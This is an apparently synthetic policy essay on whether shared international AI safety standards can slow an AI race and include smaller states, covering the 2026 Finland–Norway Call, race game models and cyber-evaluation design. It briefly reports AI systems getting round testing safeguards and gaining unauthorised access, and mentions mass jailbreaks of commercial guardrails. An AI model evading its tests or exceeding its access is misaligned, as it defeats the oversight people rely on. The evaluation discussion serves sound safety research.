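# Whether shared international AI safety standards can prevent an arms race and let smaller nations take part

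## The claim and the steps it depends on

International AI safety standards are written specifications, shared between countries, of how developers must test, document, secure or limit AI systems. Supporters claim that common standards would slow what many people call an AI arms race, the rivalry between the companies and states that build the most capable systems, or make it safer. They also claim that standards would give smaller countries that build no such systems, but have to live with what others build, a share in the technology and in its rules.

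On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that brings the two concerns together. It addresses frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and the companies that train them, known as frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaders begin by warning that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then make three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in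 all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification (methods for checking that another party is keeping to an agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The leaders say oversight must grow "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That condition does not require narrowing the gap, and it covers access to AI's benefits rather than a part in building it. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, can use a model that no Kenyan company had the means to train. In their second demand, the leaders do offer a share in judging the technology. The declaration also does not outright suggest a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted. The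 claim therefore goes further than the Call on both preventing an arms race and letting smaller nations take part.

The official launch list has 22 names from 20 countries, because Finland is listed twice (president and prime minister) and one name is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language release, gives the same figures, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reports that leaders from 31 countries took part in an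 online meeting about the Call on 28 October, but taking part did not amount to endorsing it. The Call remains open to new endorsers. The United States and China had not endorsed it at the launch, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that Britain, France, Japan and India had not either.

The Call is not binding. The leaders set up no UN agency, technical thresholds or global testing regime, as the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, and governments would have to negotiate these. The October meeting led to a modest next step, with experts from interested countries due to discuss possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported. The UN machinery they could build on is new. A UN timeline dates the mandate for an AI governance model to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both agreed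 in 2024.

Finland and Norway were not the first to pair restraint with sharing. Two months earlier, the people behind the text that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists carried as *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) had asked governments and developers for both, under a heading about disarming the next arms race. They wanted restraint in the most destabilising uses of AI, and they wanted benefit sharing, which means arrangements that give other countries compute, models, money or skills, often in return for accepting rules. (Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models.)

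### Pledges, standards, laws and treaties

People tend to use "common standards" to refer to four different instruments. The weakest is the voluntary pledge, because those who break it face little more than embarrassment. Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French firm Mistral, recently signed one called the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit added that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce this.

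A technical standard is more precise than a pledge but not, by itself, more binding. A company might pledge to test its models before release. A standard would specify which tests to run, who runs them, what access they have to the model, and what result counts as a pass, so that two competent examiners would reach the same finding about the same model. A law binds anyone who lives or sells within a state's jurisdiction, and a court can punish violations. A treaty binds states to one another, and it binds a company only when a state turns it into domestic law.

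Each of these can lead to another. The signatories in Paris also promised to develop and follow common technical standards, so their pledge may produce some. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leaders signed a voluntary declaration and agreed on a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. According to the UK government's account of the summit, the institutes were to share information about models and make their technical work compatible. Such work can produce common test methods long before any parliament votes on them.

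A standard becomes binding when a law or a contract refers to it. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way. Legislators wrote the general duties and left much of the detail to standards bodies, and a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. A government department that refuses to buy uncertified systems gets a similar effect by contract. One country can also adopt rules made elsewhere. Norway is outside the EU and has no vote on its laws, yet the AI Act is set to become Norwegian law, as the offshore safety regulator Havtil notes in *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*. A seminar Havtil reported on stressed Norway's part in international standards work, where the country does have a say. Laws can also influence standards. After a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, the European Council's president, António Costa,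 argued that experience with the AI Act puts the EU in a position to help shape international standards, as reported in InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues proposed a treaty of the kind used in climate policy, in which states first agree on general duties and negotiate the details later. Others would start with prohibitions. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures urged states to settle together on "red lines" that AI must not cross, with the end of 2026 as the deadline, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

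Some critics doubt that countries should begin with international coordination. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded to the speeches and appeals of that UN week. He welcomed the calls for coordination and asked every country to act immediately through national law. He called for licences for AI systems, liability for companies, criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and exclusion from the market of any company that fails basic safety requirements. This last measure, a market-access condition, could give a standard force without a treaty if developers would be very reluctant to lose that market.

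### Three races, and two kinds of smaller state

An AI arms race is a rivalry in which states or companies speed up AI development for fear that another will get there first. It need not involve weapons. Companies compete for customers and investment. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause out of worry that commercial incentives would crowd out safety. By June 2026 Anthropic itself thought that slowing down worldwide would probably be good, if it were possible. States compete for economic and strategic power, and those that ask for restraint are also in this race or would like to be. At the Dublin meeting, EU leaders discussed international safeguards and the funding of competitive European models on the same day.

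The military race is the narrowest of the three and the closest to the original meaning of "arms race". The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, warn that armed forces are building commercial AI systems into weapons prematurely. Diplomats handle autonomous weapons separately from AI safety, and the Call contains nothing specific about them. In practice, though, work on the two subjects is closely linked. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers committed to exploring both joint work on military AI and closer cooperation on safety testing.

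Smaller states, meaning every country without a frontier developer of its own, are a varied group. Some are middle powers, such as Canada and South Korea, with a market, budget or research base large enough to influence rules. Whether Canada and France belong in the group depends on where one draws the frontier, since Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral. Singapore has a tiny population but also has money and expertise, including an AI safety institute that develops evaluation tools. Its prime minister endorsed the Call, arguing that AI risks cross borders, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Moldova, which has neither Germany's market nor Singapore's money, endorsed it too.

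A memo summarised by Uppsala University (2026) lists three options for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign frontier systems and depend on whoever controls them, limit adoption and risk falling behind for good, or pool compute, energy, talent and data to build frontier models together. A poor country with little to contribute has only the first two options, unless a richer group lets it join.

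### Three promises that can come apart

The claim is that shared standards would make the AI race slower or safer, reduce the imbalance of power between states with frontier developers and states without, and let smaller states take part in developing AI. People who argue for such standards often speak as if these three results would come together.

An AI race can become safer without changing who holds power. On 20 September 2026, US and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. Such a channel might keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would leave every other country as weak as before, and perhaps weaker if the US and China began to settle the rules between themselves.

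A smaller imbalance of power may come with a faster race. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) makes the fuller case for pooling, arguing that "AI bridge powers", middle powers that combine their resources, could develop competitive frontier models. One reason it gives is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The United States alone controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Successful pooling would reduce that concentration, but it would also add another frontier developer with its own reasons to hurry.

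The most familiar case is a country that has access to AI but no power over it. In June 2026 the US government directed that foreign nationals lose access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). The Forum is an industry group that wants European alternatives, so its alarm is partly advocacy, but the episode shows that access can depend on another state's permission. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) likewise concludes that who may use a powerful model, and who may switch it off, has become a matter of governance. The directive concerned finished models, but a laboratory that trains its own model on rented foreign chips is exposed in much the same way.

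Access does not have to come through a safety standard. In March 2026, ministers agreed to explore wider access to compute in the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). In November, the United States and nine partners signed a pact to secure AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the partners, and all three had also endorsed the Call. If bilateral deals and supply-chain pacts give a smaller state what it needs, it has less to gain by joining a standard.

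### The chain of steps

Written out as premises, the claim looks like this:

1. Rivalry leads developers to take less care than they otherwise would, and a common standard changes what they have reason to do.
2. Experts can write a standard for frontier models that is specific enough to test against and can keep pace with the technology.
3. Rivals can check one another's compliance without giving away secrets they are unwilling to share.
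4. The United States and China accept the standard.
5. Failing that, a coalition of other countries can make it costly to stay outside.
6. Smaller states have a real part in writing the standard.
7. Joining brings access to AI itself, meaning compute, models and skills, as well as to documents and meetings.
8. The burden of compliance does not shut out the countries that the standard should help.
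9. The price of slower progress is one that those who pay it will bear.

Standards can make the race slower or safer only if governments have the right incentives, the standards have the right content, and compliance is properly checked. A failure in any one of these leaves a rival free to cut corners. Acceptance by the two leading powers and pressure from a coalition can partly substitute for each other, so the argument needs only enough of one or the other. The disadvantages of delay affect every part of the argument, because a government that finds them too great will leave or never join.

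A claim that depends on many conditions can be unlikely to hold even when each condition looks likely. If acceptance and pressure are counted as one condition, the first half of the claim has five: incentives, content, verification, participation and a bearable burden. If each had a 0.8 probability of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all five would hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. These figures are only an illustration, and assuming independence probably makes the result too low, because a country that can check its rival's conduct has more reason to accept a limit on its own.

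The second half of the claim, that smaller nations can take part, depends on participation, access and affordable compliance. It depends only partly on the first half. A fund for compute could help Kenya whether or not any frontier developer slowed down, but a seat on a standards committee is worth little if frontier developers ignore the committee's standards. The two halves can also conflict, because each country that gains the means to train frontier models is another that may decide to race and whose conduct the others have to check.

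## How a race lowers safety and what a common standard changes

The first premise, that rivalry lowers safety and a common standard can restore it, is hard to test because nobody can run the AI race twice. Researchers have instead built formal models, small mathematical games in which each player picks the action that serves it best given what it expects the others to do. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) when no player can do better by changing its action alone. These models help show which assumptions the premise needs and how much depends on each, though they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

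### Why the more careful team loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 technical report; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

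Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage over a loser. Armstrong and colleagues call W "enmity". At W = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth sW to it, so it gains εsW/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

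s = µ/(nW),

or at s = 1 if µ is at least nW. With two teams, µ = 1 and W = 1, each team settles at s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the winner's advantage it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

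| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, W = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, W = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, W = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, W = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher µ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less, so the risk falls. More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. At µ = 5 and W = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by W, so a close race leads to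 a low safety level.

The two-team case provides the simplest argument for a common standard. Suppose a rule raises both teams from s = 0.5 to s = 1. Both slow down equally, so each still wins half the time, but the disasters disappear and each team's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Neither team could reach this outcome alone, and both need some further reason to stay there, because a team that then trims its safety by ε gains ε from a better chance of winning and loses only ε/2 from the added risk of disaster.

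### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

That last step makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) notes that RAND developed this thought experiment in the 1950s. Each of two arrested partners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed. In a problem of trust, by contrast, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. To work in a prisoner's dilemma, a standard needs penalties or rewards large enough to make holding back the better choice. In a problem of trust, good evidence that the rival is complying may be enough.

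Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Trading capability for safety therefore always lowers a state's security, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for a disaster that hits both sides because, the paper argues, states feel the threat of defeat immediately but the threat of losing control of AI only as a future possibility. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma because states that put survival first should fear the race itself.

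In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Exactly one country reaches AGI. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), also a RAND analyst, similarly concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

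The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, made that comparison explicit. Their preprint has not been through peer review, and two of the authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The algebra is easy to check, though. Two states each decide whether to race or pause, and five quantities determine the result:

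- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, which is 0 at parity
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1
- C, the cost of losing control of the AI, as a multiple of the value of a safe win
- σ, technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead
- s, the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races

The figure of 0.85 stands for a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in the largest of which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes of this kind at least a 10% chance. The expected payoff of state i against state j is

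EU = P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

The first bracket covers the cases in which state i wins, safely or not. The second covers the cases in which its rival wins, and it also includes C because a disaster caused by the rival harms both states. If the two states behave alike, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra lead of 0.15. In this model, "pausing" means acting with the greatest possible caution rather than stopping permanently, since one of the two states still wins in the end.

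When two states are equally matched, with the value of winning set at W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the loss from a disaster. If both states pause, each gets 0.5, so racing against a pausing rival is worse than pausing once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing yields 0.182 − 0.1226C and racing yields 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9.

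When C is below 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. Armstrong and colleagues treated disaster as no worse than total defeat, which corresponds to C = 0, so their teams were bound to end up in this dilemma. Above 8.9, both states pause whatever they expect of each other, an outcome called Safe Harmony. Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and this case is called Trust.

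In that middle range, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause. At C = 4, 31% is enough. Even without penalties, a shared standard can help if it makes each side more confident that the other will pause. It can also help the two sides reach similar judgments of the danger. If one government puts C at 1 and the other at 5, the first will race whatever it expects the second to do, and the second then does better to race too.

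The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when there is a clear leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. The leader then does best to pause at any C above about 1.4, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard joins the pause only above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader holds back and the laggard races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among human players, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds without knowing when the game would end. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it gives some reason to think that it is harder to get the laggard to hold back than the leader.

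No one knows what value of C governments act on. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes that the perceived cost is rising, and the incidents of 2026 may have raised it further. But they concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

### From a pause to a standard

Most proposed standards would let development continue under conditions. The preprint does not cover that case, but its formula can illustrate it. Suppose that both states adopt a safety level of 0.95, and that a state which secretly drops to 0.85 gains speed in proportion to the difference, an extra lead of 0.10. Everything else stays as before. Two compliant states then get 0.475 − 0.05C each. A state that cheats while its rival complies wins 73% of the time and gets 0.621 − 0.123C. Mutual compliance is therefore stable only when C is above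 about 2.0. If the rival races, a state does better by complying than by racing too only when C is above about 6.3.

| Case at parity | Restraint pays if the rival also holds back | Restraint pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Pause, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Pause, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
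| Standard of 0.95, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 2.0 | C above 6.3 |

Between states that trust each other, the standard is somewhat harder to sustain than the pause. A state that cheats on the standard by lowering its safety level from 0.95 to 0.85 raises its chance of winning by 23 points and adds 10 points of risk. Cheating on the pause raises that chance by 32 points but adds 15 points of risk, so it gains less per point of risk. However, a state that complies alone is less exposed under the standard, where it still wins 27% of the time, compared with 18% under the pause. Because development continues under the standard, a 5% risk of catastrophe remains.

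These thresholds apply only to a large cut. At C = 2.5, a state that drops from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers its payoff from 0.35 to 0.31, but one that drops only to 0.93 raises it to 0.36. Small cuts stop raising the payoff only when C reaches about 3.75. A government's choice between racing and pausing is fairly visible, but it can fall short of a standard in many small ways. It has an incentive to do so even before considering how well verification would let rivals detect these small cuts.

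Safer technology can also make restraint less attractive. If better methods cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% with no loss of speed, the value of C above which a mutual pause is stable rises from 1.6 to 6.8 in the original game. States with a C of 4 that could have agreed on a pause with no risk would now race at a risk of 5%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning to limit its risks, and found that a laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or its own abilities are weak. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) cite 2021 work by Stafford's team reporting that investments in safety and in research progress are complements, so more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If that is right, rivals may use part of any shared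 safety advance to go faster.

A race also leaves less time for safety research, whatever share of effort goes to it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat developers as safe only while their systems' capabilities stay below the level they know how to handle. When development speeds up, researchers have less time to study systems at each level before the next arrives. A standard that requires more safety work but does not limit the speed of development would address only part of the problem.

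Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, a race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes to capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Requiring every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, would cut it only to 53.6%. One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

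Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in his model the race continues as before. The 75% and 18 months in his scenario are the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, the model could not reproduce the assumed race. However, the distinction between rules about safety effort and rules about pace does not depend on these numbers, and many proposed standards contain only rules about safety effort.

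A safety rule can also do harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) and a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), model a race over many rounds in which teams choose each round whether to take precautions. Skipping precautions is faster but makes a setback more likely, and only the teams that took the risk lose their gains in a setback. This describes a faulty commercial product better than a catastrophe that hits everyone. In such a race, if setbacks are unlikely, forcing every team to take every precaution delays useful products and prevents little harm. The case for a strict common standard is therefore strongest for systems whose failures would harm people who had no part in taking the risk.

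### What rivals should know about each other

Common standards usually require developers to report what their systems can do. If ignorance of capabilities is safest, as Armstrong and colleagues found, such reporting might make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues reworked the model to see how far this result holds. The team with the highest score always wins in the original model, but in theirs a better performance only improves a state's chance of winning. The more decisive the race, the more a small lead improves that chance.

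When states publish their capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, but those that find they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

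Much depends on whether rivals can respond to what they learn. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose that full-speed development by both companies would raise their profits by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Slowing to that pace would cut their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both do better by slowing down together once racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year.

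Among the simple strategies that Fudenberg and Koh compare, racing is the only stable pattern when the risk is low. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, and when the risk is high, only restraint is. Roussel and colleagues' model, which uses different mathematics, has the same sequence when competitors are evenly matched. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research widens the range in which restraint works, but racing remains stable at low enough risk, however fast that research gets. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

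Openness is harmful in the 2013 model mainly because the teams act only once, so they can use what they learn to cut corners on safety but not to respond to a rival's cheating. Knowing that a rival is close behind can make a state reckless, but if the problem is a lack of trust, states need to know that their rivals are keeping their promises. A standard could provide more information about compliance than about progress, for instance by having inspectors report whether a developer complied without publishing how capable its systems are.

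In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps, who is concerned with miscalculation between states, argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage, who is concerned with accidents and misuse as well as war, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which rivals in a faster race have little reason to offer.

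### Restraint over time

A mutual pause that is stable at first may become unstable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled an agreement in which a leading country and a follower six months behind stop increasing capabilities but continue safety research. Without an agreement, the leader in this model could halt for 12 months before the follower caught up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

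Under an agreement, each country needs time to respond if the other advances in secret. But chips keep accumulating during the pause. After two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. Eventually, that monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to about 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also commit to extra safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

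The dates depend on invented national payoffs, but the mechanism does not. A standard that fixes a capability limit and ignores the growth of compute becomes harder to keep every month. In Gan's model, when the follower keeps racing, some unilateral domestic rules that reduce the leader's own risk raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

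### How much winning is worth

Every threshold above falls if the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. Under the illustrative standard of 0.95, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the required C from 2.0 to 1.1. So it matters a lot whether the first country to build AGI would dominate the others.

Katzke and Futerman accept that premise for the sake of argument, but see it as a reason not to race. They say that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. In the formula's terms, a world with a high W is also likely to have a high C. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that a country that races may lose. They note that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence,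 so an American push to get there first could provoke China to compete.

Others doubt that a lead would be decisive or lasting. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Kreps, argues that even a country with enormous AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which would have decoys, dispersal and other countermeasures. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But test scores are a weak guide to strategic advantage, and if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow.

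When rivals catch up quickly, winning is worth less, which favours restraint, but the rivals also move closer to parity. With the clear leader described earlier, a mutual race is stable only while C is below about 1.4, whereas at parity it remains possible up to 8.9. Close rivals can settle on a pause at a lower C, but they therefore depend far more on trusting each other to keep it.

Leaders' beliefs about the prize matter as much as the facts, because a government that wrongly thinks the winner takes everything will behave as if that were true. Rivals could try to lower the stakes by agreeing in advance to share the technology or its benefits with whoever comes second, which would reduce W directly. But this would share benefits only between the two strongest parties, with no commitment to anyone else.

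### Countries that are not in the game

Two-player models leave out smaller states. Norway and Kenya would suffer from a disaster, but they have no moves or payoffs in the model. A result that cooperation between two powers is stable therefore does not show whether other countries would have a say in its terms or receive any of the technology. The winner's advantage measures what the loser of the race gets, but not the share of a country that never entered.

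An agreement that is good for the players may not suit outsiders. Gan's common rule for the three companies maximises their joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses and gains. A country concerned about damage to its own people might want the companies to go more slowly than they would agree among themselves, while one that badly needed better medicines or harvests might want them to go faster.

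The models that allow for more players treat every added player as a racer. With µ = 1 and W = 1 in the original model, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when nobody knows any team's capability. Roussel and colleagues expect extra states with serious capacity to shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational. By that reasoning, a pooled frontier project among middle powers would increase the danger, and a merger of existing competitors would reduce it. It would take a different kind of model to represent smaller states that want access to AI without entering the race, or that use their markets or their place in the chip supply chain to influence the racers.

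## What a safety standard for frontier AI would have to specify

The race models reduce caution to a single number, the safety level. Nobody can measure that number in a real company, so a standard has to specify things an examiner can observe. If it specifies them poorly, rivals cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and dishonest developers may break a limit that all of them have signed.

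### One requirement, from principle to test

Most governments and companies could sign the rule "no release of a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks" as it stands, because it leaves open almost every detail that would burden them. To turn it into a standard, its writers would have to specify those details, starting with where the rule begins to apply.

A standard would have to define "serious help", which could mean enabling a beginner to attack a bank or saving an expert a week's work. Some developers already use more exact wording. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a "high" level of cyber risk as the ability to automate attacks from end to end, or to find and exploit software flaws that matter in practice. Researchers can measure help more directly with an uplift study, in which one group attempts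 a task with the model and another attempts it without. The standard would also have to define "release", which might cover selling access online, publishing the model's parameters, or using the model inside the company that built it.

The usual test of hacking skill is a "capture the flag" task, in which the AI has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the international network of AI safety institutes gave two sets of these tasks to two open models, E and F. Cybench has 40 tasks at a professional level, and Intercode has 79 much easier ones. In one series of runs, Model E solved an average of 10.5% of Cybench and 67.5% of Intercode, and Model F solved 8.2% and 56.5%. Under a rule that held back any model able to solve half the tasks,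 both models would have been released if the test were Cybench and held back if it were Intercode.

The pass mark also depends on how examiners count attempts. Each model had ten tries at every task, and on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks Model F succeeded on some tries and failed on others. An average treats those tasks as partial failures, but an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. Examiners also have to cap how much text a model may produce on a task. Model E hit the cap on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, and doubling the cap hardly helped. A more capable model might have succeeded with the extra text, so a cap that is high enough for one generation of models could lead examiners to underestimate the next.

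If a model crosses the threshold, the developer could train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse, or reserve its strongest abilities for vetted users, and the standard would have to specify how much resistance to misuse is enough. Refusals alone are a weak barrier. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 commercial systems. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, need a different test because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. An examiner would have to retrain the model for harmful use and then measure what it can do.

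A model's developer knows it best but also has the most to gain if it passes. An outside examiner needs suitable working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises from AEF-1, an existing standard for third-party evaluations. Examiners should at least be able to ask the model any question, have enough computing power and time to be thorough, and control their own methods and how they present the results.

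A standard would have to specify what happens when a model fails a safety test, which might be a delay, a restricted release or a report to a regulator. It would also need a rule for retests, because a company that can repeat the same test as often as it likes can adjust the model until it passes without making it much safer.

### Rules about process and rules about results

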